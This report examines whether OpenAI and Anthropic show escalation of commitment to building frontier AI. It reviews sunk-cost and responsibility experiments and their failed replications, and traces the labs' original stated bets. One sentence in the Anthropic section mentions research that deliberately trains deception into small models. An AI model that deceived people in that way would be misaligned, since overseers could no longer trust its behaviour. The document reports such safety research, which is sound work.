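# Escalation of commitment at AI labs founded to make frontier AI safe

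## What escalation of commitment is and why it matters for these labs

Escalation of commitment, a term from the psychology of organisations, means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action because one chose it, even though the evidence available at the time favours changing it. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, list studies that found it in stock analysts, supervisors, professional basketball teams and bank managers who kept bad loans on the books. This report is about OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Both began from the belief that building such systems was a way to make them safe. The question is whether the people who decided to build them would be able to see it if that decision were mistaken.

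People at the labs have raised a version of this worry themselves. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected AI to transform most knowledge work soon, but added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Knowing about a bias may not protect people much from it, though. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) found that students who had taken economics courses, where teachers warn against this error, were as likely to make it as anyone else.

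Arkes and Blumer also give the example of a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one and come along. As they get ready to leave, a blizzard begins. The winner decides to stay home, but the friend still wants to go to avoid wasting the twelve dollars the ticket cost.

Those twelve dollars are a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The friend has lost them either way, so both people face the same question of whether the game is worth going out in the storm. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody uses this comparison to define honouring sunk costs. A person does so if they choose one option but would have chosen the other had they not sunk the cost and everything else been the same.

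The economist Richard Thaler explained the friend's choice by proposing that each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of x dollars hurts by √x, the storm is as bad as losing $4 (so it hurts by 2), and the game gives 2 units of pleasure. The winner, who paid nothing, is indifferent, since 2 − 2 = 0. The friend already feels the $12 as a loss, so staying home leaves the friend at −√12, or about −3.5. Going leaves the friend at 2 − √(12 + 4) = −2, which is better because the storm adds only about 0.5 to the hurt the friend already feels.

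Self-justification is a different mechanism, and a more worrying one for the labs. It means interpreting evidence so that one's own earlier decision still looks right, to oneself or to others. Suppose the friend had talked a whole group into the trip, and now thinks the forecast is exaggerated and the roads are probably clear. The earlier decision has changed the friend's view of the weather, so the friend is no longer knowingly braving a storm to save twelve dollars. In one of their questionnaires, Arkes and Blumer described an aircraft project that a competitor had already beaten with a better plane. Students who read that the company had spent most of the budget put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among students who read that it had spent nothing. The difference is modest, and the researchers could not tell whether the higher estimate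 caused the wish to continue or followed from it.

### Persistence that is not escalation

Kelly and Milkman reserve the term "escalation of commitment" for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise, and they note that putting more into a failing investment is often the best thing to do. Most people who stick with a difficult project are not escalating. To accuse someone of escalation is to claim that the evidence favoured a change and that the person continued because the course was their own. An outsider can't directly observe whether either claim is true. Someone with excellent reasons to continue will raise more money, hire more people and defend the plan in public, just as someone who is escalating would.

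Tu Youyou's search for a malaria drug is a good illustration. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) recounts that Tu combed through some 2,000 traditional Chinese recipes, while most scientists were trying synthetic compounds, before she found the substance in wormwood that most modern treatments are based on. Halfway through, a colleague would have seen years of work and no drug. But one recipe's failure was little evidence that the next would fail, so the failures gave only weak grounds for stopping.

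Some researchers doubt the usual picture of stubborn, proud decision makers, even for projects that do go wrong. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) simulated a manager recommitting resources to a project and produced the familiar pattern of overspending, even though the simulated manager made no decision errors. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Drummond and Kingstone Hodgson, 1996) studied a failing decision in a local government department with a reputation for corruption and incompetence, and concluded that even there persistence was not necessarily irrational.

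The outcome also doesn't show whether the decision to continue was sound. *Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) describes an oil venture in the Libyan desert that had drilled for seven years and found nothing. Head office ordered the crew home, but the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the largest oil fields in the world. The find made the venture a success, but it did not make drilling the last ten feet a well-reasoned decision, and a dry hole would not have shown that the earlier years of drilling were foolish.

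People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 participants about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that it succeeded and others that it failed. The odds at the time of the decision were the same, yet participants rated the decision to operate 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower after a failure. Even those who said that outcomes should not count showed a clear difference. The same habit could distort a judgement of an AI lab, by making its leaders' decision to continue seem irrational after a disaster or correct after a quiet decade.

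### The two labs and their bet

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and is best known for ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Both labs work at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves, so a lab that wants to stay there has to keep building stronger systems.

They share a frontier-participation strategy, which is to build models at or near the frontier in the belief that this makes AI safer than staying out would. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and Anthropic held that the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, so researchers would need to have such systems. The strategy only requires people at each lab to believe that the world is safer with the lab in it, not that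 building frontier AI is safe. The labs also have to weigh any benefit against the acceleration they cause, which is the AI progress, by a lab and by rivals reacting to it, that would not have come as soon without that lab.

Drummond lists four features of situations in which escalation can occur, and three plainly fit the labs. The labs have invested heavily. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. The labs also have repeated opportunities to stop, since each new model is a fresh decision. Nobody knows what would follow from stopping or from continuing. The remaining feature is feedback that increasingly suggests that important expectations will go unmet. The labs and their critics disagree about whether the labs have received such feedback.

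### Why this bet is hard to judge from the inside

The labs announced their bet publicly, and staff joined and investors put in money partly because of it. Reversing course would mean admitting failure to all of them. Drummond observes that admitting failure in public can be more damaging than admitting it in private, and audiences do seem to reward steadfastness. In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults in all. Participants rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. A lab leader who fears that changing course would look weak may therefore be right. Publicity also has a benefit, because outsiders can hold a lab to the reasons it has published.

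The bet is also part of how the people who made it see themselves morally. *Desire for a positive moral self-regard exacerbates escalation of commitment* (Schaumberg and Wiltermuth, 2014) reports three experiments in which people had to decide whether to continue a failing project. They escalated more often when the project aimed to help others in need than when it aimed to benefit themselves, and the researchers attributed this to the wish to think well of oneself morally. That wish is probably strong in someone who entered AI to prevent a catastrophe. A founder who gives up the bet may have to conclude that years of work increased the danger they set out to reduce, and not just that a product did not sell, as with an ordinary company. This extrapolates from experiments to people with far more at stake, and those who care most about the result may also check it most carefully.

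The labs get their most important results late. A bank learns within a few years whether a borrower repays, but the labs can't observe how systems much more capable than people behave until such systems exist. Anthropic itself warned that, until then, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones, so years of well-behaved models are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Signs of danger are also ambiguous. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the risks are now "clearly here" and called for binding regulation. A supporter can take this as proof that the world needs a careful lab at the frontier, while a critic can reply that the danger has grown during the years when the strategy was supposed to contain it.

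Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had not existed. If rivals adopt a safety practice that Anthropic introduced, they may have copied it, or they may have been heading there anyway under pressure from governments and customers. If models improve faster than anyone expected, OpenAI may have set the pace or merely kept up with it. This uncertainty makes it easy to explain setbacks without faulting the decision to found the lab. Kelly and Milkman report that escalation is more pronounced when people can blame a setback on outside events, and a frontier lab can always blame reckless competitors and slow legislators, sometimes with good reason. Critics have the same difficulty, because they cannot observe the slower, safer world that they believe would have existed without the labs.

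This is a reason to put less weight on the founders' confidence and more on evidence that someone without their history would accept. It doesn't show that either lab is escalating.

### A wrong premise or poor execution

The strategy could be failing for two different reasons. The premise may be wrong, and having a safety-minded lab at the frontier does not make AI safer, however well the lab is run. Or such a lab could help, but this one has executed the strategy poorly by rushing its releases, neglecting its research or letting its rules slip.

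Two machines that IESE Business School discusses show the difference between a false premise and a sound idea whose first product fails. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, despite mounting evidence that it could never be profitable. Better engineering would not have rescued it, because the commercial premise was false. Apple's Lisa, a desktop computer launched in 1983 at $10,000, also failed, but Apple put its windows, icons and mouse into the Macintosh a year later, and that way of using a computer lasted.

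If the problem is poor execution, the remedy is new leadership, firmer rules or a second attempt by other people. Anthropic's founders seem to have made this kind of judgement, since they left one frontier lab and started another. If the premise is wrong, the remedy is to leave the frontier or work to slow it down.

People inside a project are tempted to blame its problems on poor execution, because that leaves the original decision intact. Drummond describes TAURUS, a large computer project led by the London Stock Exchange. When it was more than eighteen months late, a member of the group monitoring it said that the project team still believed they knew how to make it work, and that it would only take longer and cost a bit more. Outside critics tend to make the opposite error and treat every broken promise as proof that the whole idea is wrong.

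The hardest cases lie between the two. Suppose a lab weakens a safety rule because a competitor is about to overtake it. If better managers would have kept the rule, the fault is in the execution. But the lapse is evidence against the premise if any lab that has to stay at the frontier would sooner or later do the same, because then the strategy itself causes it. One lapse is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. The same lapse at several labs, under different leaders, would suggest that the premise is at fault.

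### The order of the judgement

A board member, employee, regulator or critic can follow eight steps to judge whether a lab is escalating its commitment. The order matters mainly because someone who starts with the founders' psychology will find a motive for almost anything.

1. Learn what the experiments support. The field grew from a 1976 study by the psychologist Barry Staw, whose record in later replications is weak: FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry, part of an atlas of such attempts, lists one mixed result and one failure.
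2. Write down the original bet in the labs' own words, including what they expected to happen. Drummond points out that blurred expectations make failure hard to recognise and easy to contest.
3. Weigh the evidence for and against the strategy, and ask of each item whether it would look different if the strategy were failing.
4. Calculate from today. Past spending drops out, but what it bought does not: a lab that already has skilled staff and strong models faces a different choice from a group starting with nothing.
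5. Examine how the stated reasons changed. New reasons may reflect learning, or they may have arrived just as the old ones failed.
6. Compare people with different stakes, such as founders, later recruits and those who left. If they see the same evidence and disagree along the lines of what each has invested, that is a warning sign.
7. Check the stopping rules, the conditions set in advance under which a lab said it would halt or change course, and find out what happened when a lab came close to one.
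8. Test whether a proclaimed change is real. A lab that calls for a slowdown has changed course only if it then does something that the old strategy would not have led it to do anyway.

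## What experiments show about sticking with a failing choice

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played the chief financial officer of a struggling fictional company. The board had approved an extra $10 million for research and development, to go to either the consumer products division or the industrial products division. Each student read ten years of sales and earnings for both divisions, picked one and briefly wrote down why. The figures gave little reason to prefer either. Over the decade, industrial products went from a yearly profit of $15.3 million to a loss of $0.8 million, and consumer products from a profit of $14.4 million to a loss of $0.6 million, according to Staw's case materials as reprinted in *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993).

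The story then jumped ahead five years. The board now had $20 million to give, and each student could split it between the two divisions however they chose. Before deciding, half of the students learned that the division they had backed was profitable again and that the other division's losses had grown. The rest learned the opposite. Both versions used the same figures with the division names swapped. In each, one division ended the period earning $1.3 million a year and the other losing $4.2 million.

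Staw also varied who had made the first decision. Some students made it themselves, while others started at the second round and read that a previous executive had made it. This divided about 240 students into four groups, one for each combination of responsibility and result.

Students who had chosen a division put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into it if it had done badly, but only 46% (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. Bad news made less difference among students who had inherited the first decision. Staw concluded that people responsible for a failure invest more to justify their choice.

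Nobody can say what the right split of the $20 million was, so the students who had not made the first choice serve as a comparison group. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that this is why researchers compare people who made the first decision with people who did not, and who should view the trouble more impartially. If both groups see the same bad figures and the first group invests more, the difference is the responsibility effect.

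### Attempts to repeat the result

The first failure to repeat Staw's result came within a decade. In 1985 Ming and Alan Singer gave 96 people the conditions that had produced his highest figure, a choice of their own followed by bad results. The participants put only 46% of the money back into that choice.

Armstrong and colleagues expected the effect to carry over to marketing. They kept Staw's case and figures but changed the research budget to an advertising or product design budget, and they let every participant make the first choice. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, participants put 54.1% of the budget back into their first choice after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Only two of the seven comparisons showed a difference in the same direction as Staw's, and chance could easily explain both.

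*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) is the closest modern repeat of Staw's experiment. The researchers translated his case into Polish, restored all four groups and recruited 425 people online and by word of mouth. They kept 365 after excluding those who had answered too quickly or too slowly. Participants gave somewhat more to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Responsibility had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.83, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and neither did the combination of responsibility and failure on which Staw's claim rests (p = 0.70). The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, so an effect as large as his would have been hard to miss, but a small one could have gone undetected.

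Białek and colleagues left out the written justification that Staw had asked for. If escalation comes from a need to defend a choice, writing the defence down may contribute to it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published much longer defences of their choices. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found no effect, so leaving it out is not a very good explanation for the Polish result.

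Other researchers have found something like Staw's pattern. Schultze and colleagues ran a German version in which 269 students had €8 million to split in the second round. Students who had chosen a division themselves, and had no chance to ask for more information, gave it 59% of the money after bad results and 46% after good ones. Other students first had to select reports they would like to see, but they never read them because the experimenters then announced that time and money had run out. Among these students, those who had chosen the failing division gave it 47%, and those who had inherited it gave it 45%. Thinking about what they would want to know may have been enough to remove the effect, although the researchers had set out to test something else.

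The table gives the share of the second sum that people who had made the first choice put back into it.

| Experiment | Participants | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer (1985) | 96 | 46% | not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, mean of seven comparisons | 365 | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Schultze and colleagues, no reports on offer | 91 | 59.0% | 46.0% |
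| Schultze and colleagues, reports on offer | 91 | 46.8% | 38.9% |

More recent work has not settled the matter. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, examined whether handing a failing project to someone new helps. They found no evidence of stability over time in the first of their two experiments, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the overall result as mixed. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used methods from experimental economics, a field that usually pays people according to their choices. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for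 Staw.

The responsibility effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is likely to be smaller than the 1976 figures suggest, and nobody has established what those conditions are. One experiment found it in German participants but not in Chinese ones, and others found it when people judged the performance of an employee they had hired. These findings justify checking whether a lab's founders are reading the evidence fairly. Critics sometimes use the research to infer that founders are misreading the evidence because they founded the lab, but the findings are far too weak to support that inference.

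### Money already spent

People can also feel bound by money that somebody else decided to spend. Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement makes people feel more bound by past spending.

Their simplest test asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and later a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and they could not return or resell either ticket. The money was spent either way, so the only remaining difference was that Wisconsin would be more fun. Yet 33 of the 61 chose the more expensive Michigan trip.

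They also ran a test with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre paid the full $15, $13 or $8, with the price assigned at random. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets each on average, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. This famous experiment is not strong evidence, because each group had fewer than twenty people and the difference only just passed a lenient statistical test. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people's commitment depends on how much they spent. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed reliably.

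The largest effect came from the aircraft scenario. When the company had spent 90% of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the rest, although a competitor was already selling a better plane. Only 10 of 60 said they would put $1 million into the same idea when the company had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer worried that $1 million suggested a cheap and inferior plane, so they asked another group about spending $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

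However, only the first group was offered a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Some of the 41 students may have thought that even a second-best plane was worth $1 million, in which case they were not honouring a sunk cost.

Later studies suggest that the sunk-cost effect is easier to find in hypothetical scenarios than in behaviour. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants honoured sunk costs in the usual scenarios. When the same people had to make actual choices in a task, they were less inclined to continue after a larger investment. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, however, replicated the effect in 2021. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies from 1996 on people's dislike of waste and replicated two of them.

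People can also be influenced by what someone else has invested. In one experiment that Białek and colleagues cite, people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* likewise reports that participants persisted more when a partner had invested effort. Someone who joined a lab last year may therefore be influenced by what its founders invested, which would make newcomers a less impartial baseline than Staw's design assumes.

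*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of research on what causes escalation and compared the main theories. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) quotes its conclusion that researchers had concentrated on features of the project and the psychology of the individual, and had neglected social and structural causes. This gap matters for judging OpenAI or Anthropic, because investors, staff, rivals and public promises are a large part of what could keep a lab on its course. The pooled average will also be too high if researchers tended to publish the experiments that found an effect, and the failed replications give some reason to suspect they did.

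The two causes of sticking with a failing choice that researchers have studied most are money already spent and responsibility for the first decision. The evidence is stronger for money already spent, at least in questionnaires, but critics of founders usually have responsibility in mind.

### Committing in front of others

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgement gave in to the group less often than students who had only formed one in their heads. Writing it down was enough to make them hold to it more firmly, even though they had no money at stake and no project to protect.

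In that experiment, commitment made the students less responsive to outside pressure, which happened to push them toward the wrong answer, so those who held on were right. A lab's public statements may similarly help its leaders keep a safety promise when investors want them to drop it, but may also make those leaders slow to accept that the founding strategy is failing.

In 1979, Staw and Frederick Fox had participants play administrators, and varied whether their jobs were insecure and whether their superiors had initially resisted the policy. The "trapped" administrators, who faced both pressures, stayed more committed to the policy than the others. People in this position have a reason to continue, because if they reversed the policy they would prove their opponents right and might lose their jobs. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a choice can be irrational for a firm but rational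 for the manager who makes it.

Feedback can also threaten a person's idea of who they are. Białek and colleagues list protecting self-identity among the known causes of escalation, citing 1986 work by Joel Brockner and colleagues. People who see themselves as good judges of a problem have more to lose by admitting a misjudgement than people who think they were unlucky.

How other people judge the decision maker matters too. In 1980 Staw and Jerry Ross found that readers thought best of administrators who stuck to one policy and eventually succeeded. Dorison and colleagues tested a case in which success was unlikely. They told 429 Americans about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive cut the company's losses. On average, readers rated the executive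 who carried on higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference for ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers also rated the executive who carried on as funnier, so part of the effect may be a generally favorable impression.

In a second experiment, observers could entrust some of their own bonus money to another player. They handed over 60% to players who had carried on and 47% to players who had stopped. A third experiment suggests this trust was partly justified. Real participants decided both whether to carry on and how much money to return, and those who carried on gave back 35% of what they were entrusted with, compared with 31% for those who stopped. That difference is small, and the researchers excluded more than four in ten recruits for failing questions about the instructions. In a dissertation, Umphres reached similar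 conclusions about how observers see people who escalate, but Umphres also worked on these experiments, so the dissertation is not independent confirmation.

It is less clear that people escalate more when others are watching. In the third experiment, participants whose choice was visible carried on about as often as those whose choice was private. The researchers think this may be because people had already absorbed what others expect of them. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports instead that participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decision. For now, the first result is more reliable because it comes from 1,589 people and a test planned in advance, while the second surprised the researchers who found it. Neither setting resembles the situation of a lab leader who has made the same argument for years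 to employees, legislators and the press.

### Whether persisting was an error

In 1987 the management scholar Michael Bowen objected that the experiments had not shown that anyone made a mistake. Participants had received equivocal evidence, meaning evidence consistent with a strategy either working or failing. Some of them, faced with a real dilemma, carried on, and researchers called this an error without showing that stopping was better.

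In Staw's own figures, the failing division lost a total of $14.9 million over five years, while the other made about $1 million. These totals don't show what each division would do with the next $10 million, which is what a sensible investor would want to know. The failing division might have lost twice as much without its research money, or it might have been a year away from a successful product. Research is also slow to pay off, so early losses are weak evidence that it has failed.

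In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, 31% of participants said afterwards that they had not had enough information to decide, and in a second experiment, 61% would have liked more. Participants gave mostly sensible reasons for their choices. They wanted to spread the money because they were unsure, or to avoid an abrupt change before they knew more. Staw had told students they had all the information they needed, which Armstrong and colleagues came to regard as misleading.

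Defenders of the research can reply that they don't need to know the right answer. Both groups of students saw the same figures, so if those who made the first choice invested more, something other than the figures must have influenced them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that a bias influenced them. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas people who inherit a choice include many who would have chosen differently. In 2009, Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues used this difference to reinterpret the responsibility effect as a result of preferences that people already held.

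An example with numbers shows how this could happen without any error. Suppose two people agree that results this bad are twice as likely from a division that will never recover as from one that will. The person who chose the division began 80% confident that it would recover, which is odds of 4 to 1. The bad results halve the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The person who inherited the choice began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the same results halve them to 1 to 2, or 33%. The first person will now invest much more than the second, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

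The same reasoning applies to the founders of a lab. They were more confident than outsiders to begin with, so the fact that they still are is not evidence of escalation. It would be stronger evidence if the same news changed outsiders' views a lot but the founders' views very little. Checking this requires knowing what the founders believed before the news as well as what they believe now.

Schultze and colleagues offer the best evidence that responsibility can distort how people weigh information. In the last two of their four experiments, students received more information about the failing division, some favouring reinvestment and some favouring pulling out. Those who had made the first choice judged the information favouring reinvestment more favourably, which partly explained why they invested more. This fits self-justification better than a difference in starting confidence. But people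 commonly rate evidence that agrees with them as more accurate even when they have no decision to defend, so a prior preference could also produce some of this bias.

The ski-trip question is also evidence against Bowen's explanation, because nothing in it is equivocal. The students knew which trip they would enjoy more, and over half of them still picked the other one. People can therefore make the mistake even when the right choice is clear. But the trips were imaginary, and the students may only have been reacting quickly to seeing $100 next to $50.

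In other experiments, cited by Schultze and colleagues, people pulled out more readily once they had unambiguous evidence of failure. This partly supports Bowen, since it implies that many people who persist are responding to real uncertainty. It also suggests looking for bias where evidence is unclear, because people have more freedom to read such evidence in their own favour. Much of the evidence about the labs is unclear, and experiments with students cannot show whether it favours changing course.

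### From students to executives

The students in these experiments typically spent 15 to 30 minutes working on a fictional company. Some of the findings probably don't apply to people who have spent a decade on a real one.

Inexperience is probably not the main difference between students and executives. Fox and Staw reported similar results for managers and business students, and Armstrong and colleagues found that participants with work experience decided much as the others did. Past failures may matter more. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier failure changed how far people escalated in the next project, and that the effect depended on whether they had persisted with a bad project or given up a good one too early. Most students, unlike executives, have no such memories to bring to a decision. Intelligence may not protect people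 either. Białek and colleagues found no link between escalation and skill with numbers or a habit of reflection, but their sample escalated so little that they had little chance of finding one.

The effects could weaken or strengthen over time. The theatre-goers' sunk cost stopped mattering after about six months, and some experiments found that escalation fades when bad news keeps coming. These findings suggest that a decision made in 2015 or 2021 should have little influence on anyone now. But the theatre-goers paid only once, while a lab's leaders renew their commitment with each model, funding round and public defence, so their latest investment is always fairly recent. None of these experiments followed people who kept renewing a commitment for years.

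The size of the stakes is also hard to account for. Participants have little reason to be careful with imaginary money, and the work by Negrini and colleagues suggests that sunk costs may influence people less when their choices are real. Executives have strong reasons to decide well, but they also have much more to lose than participants do by admitting a mistake. An experiment that costs a participant a few euros can't show which of these motives is stronger.

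Staw's experiments also differ from AI labs in how people become responsible for the first choice, and more money or more time in the laboratory would not remove this difference. Staw assigned that responsibility, so the students who made the choice and those who inherited it were, on average, alike in every other way. Founders start a lab because they already believe in its strategy, and people who doubt it tend to leave or never join. The founders' later confidence may come from having made the choice, or from whatever led them to make it. Field studies, such as those of bank managers and the loans they had approved, involve real careers but have the same difficulty.

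Executives have advisers and can ask for more information, which most of the experiments did not allow. This should help, and choosing which reports to see seemed to help in the German experiment, but it is not a reliable safeguard. Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for a failure were as willing as anyone else to ask for critical information. In the first experiment, 61% of them asked for an assessment describing their original choice as a mistake. Their bias appeared later, when they judged the value of the information. A board member should therefore not be too reassured that a lab commissions outside reviews or publishes research on the dangers of its own models. It would be more useful to find out what the leadership did with a few unfavourable reviews. There is also doubt about making people answer for their decisions, because the one recorded attempt to replicate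 *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 study that tested this kind of remedy, failed.

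## Writing down what OpenAI and Anthropic originally bet

Nobody can check a belief like "the world is safer with this lab in it" directly against evidence, because it combines several claims, some of which could be false while others are true. Someone judging a lab can separate the claims and ask what they would expect to see if each were false. What the labs said when they made the bet is a better source than later accounts, because people who know how a decision turned out often describe their original reasons differently. For example, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's aims more than ten years after the founding, so it is evidence of what the company believes now.

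The text of OpenAI's December 2015 announcement has changed since it was published. It originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the announcement with that wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. By June 2026, the copy on the company's own site, OpenAI (2015), read "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The edit may only have been meant to tidy an awkward phrase, but it removed safety as a limit on how widely OpenAI would share AI.

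### What OpenAI bet between 2015 and 2018

The bet first appears in a private email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it with Musk's reply.

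The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. Even if nobody can stop AI, a new lab might make it arrive sooner, or push Google to take less care. Altman also had to believe that the new lab would behave better than Google, and that this would outweigh any harm from adding a competitor. He argued for neither belief in the email, which is understandable in a few lines meant to open a conversation, but a critic would want to check both.

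Altman's email was about stopping AI, not slowing it. He had already asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy covered that March in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Ideally, he wrote, regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point might have to develop them on computers cut off from any network. In the May email, he also promised to support all regulation. A law that slowed AI would therefore have been compatible with OpenAI's original bet.

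The blog post is harder to reconcile with the idea that safety research requires frontier models. Altman wrote that the research needed for such safeguards was "almost entirely separate" from the work then under way to build AI. If that was right, a lab could have done safety research without building frontier systems. The case for founding OpenAI seems to have depended mainly on who would build advanced AI first.

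*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains more details of the plan. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The public announcement three weeks later named no rival and did not mention being first. It said that once human-level AI was within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, so the omission of the competitive part of the bet is unsurprising.

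OpenAI also bet that spreading AI widely would make it safer, an argument Anthropic did not make in *Core views on AI safety*. Altman argued in an interview that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people contain the bad ones. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an essay from that December, objected to treating a superhuman intelligence as something people will simply "use", like a microwave. Who owns such a system matters much less if nobody can control it.

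In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that openness might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk and the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. This matters for judging escalation because publishing less was part of the private plan from early on, though outsiders had little way of knowing it.

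OpenAI made its most direct case for being at the frontier in its 2018 Charter, which said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society effectively. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a claim about influence, and it would hold even if researchers could do all the necessary safety work on small models. But OpenAI did not explain how technical leadership would produce influence, or how it would recognise if it hadn't. It also worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. It did not discuss whether its own pursuit of leadership might cause such a race.

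### What Anthropic bet

Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders had believed that more computing power would keep making models better, almost without limit, but would not by itself give them good values. The company's fullest early statement of its strategy, *Core views on AI safety*, dates from March 2023, two years after the founding and a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had therefore already seen some of the results of its bet when it wrote the bet down.

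Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs frontier models:

- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
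- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

A footnote added that access to another company's models through an interface would not be enough, because Anthropic had to develop systems itself to study a model's inner workings and retrain it.

These reasons support being at the frontier to different degrees. Testing debate takes a large model, but one a year behind the best might be enough. Studying problems that first appear near human level requires a frontier model, but only once the frontier has reached that level. Anthropic also planned to do some of its most sensitive research on small models, deliberately training traits such as deception into systems too weak to cause harm. It further argued for being close to the frontier because an organisation needs practical knowledge to build new safety research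 into real systems quickly. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns how a lab applies research and does not show that the research itself needs a frontier model.

Anthropic acknowledged that the strategy could backfire. It said it must make every effort to avoid safety research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic called this a balancing act and did not say how much acceleration would be too much.

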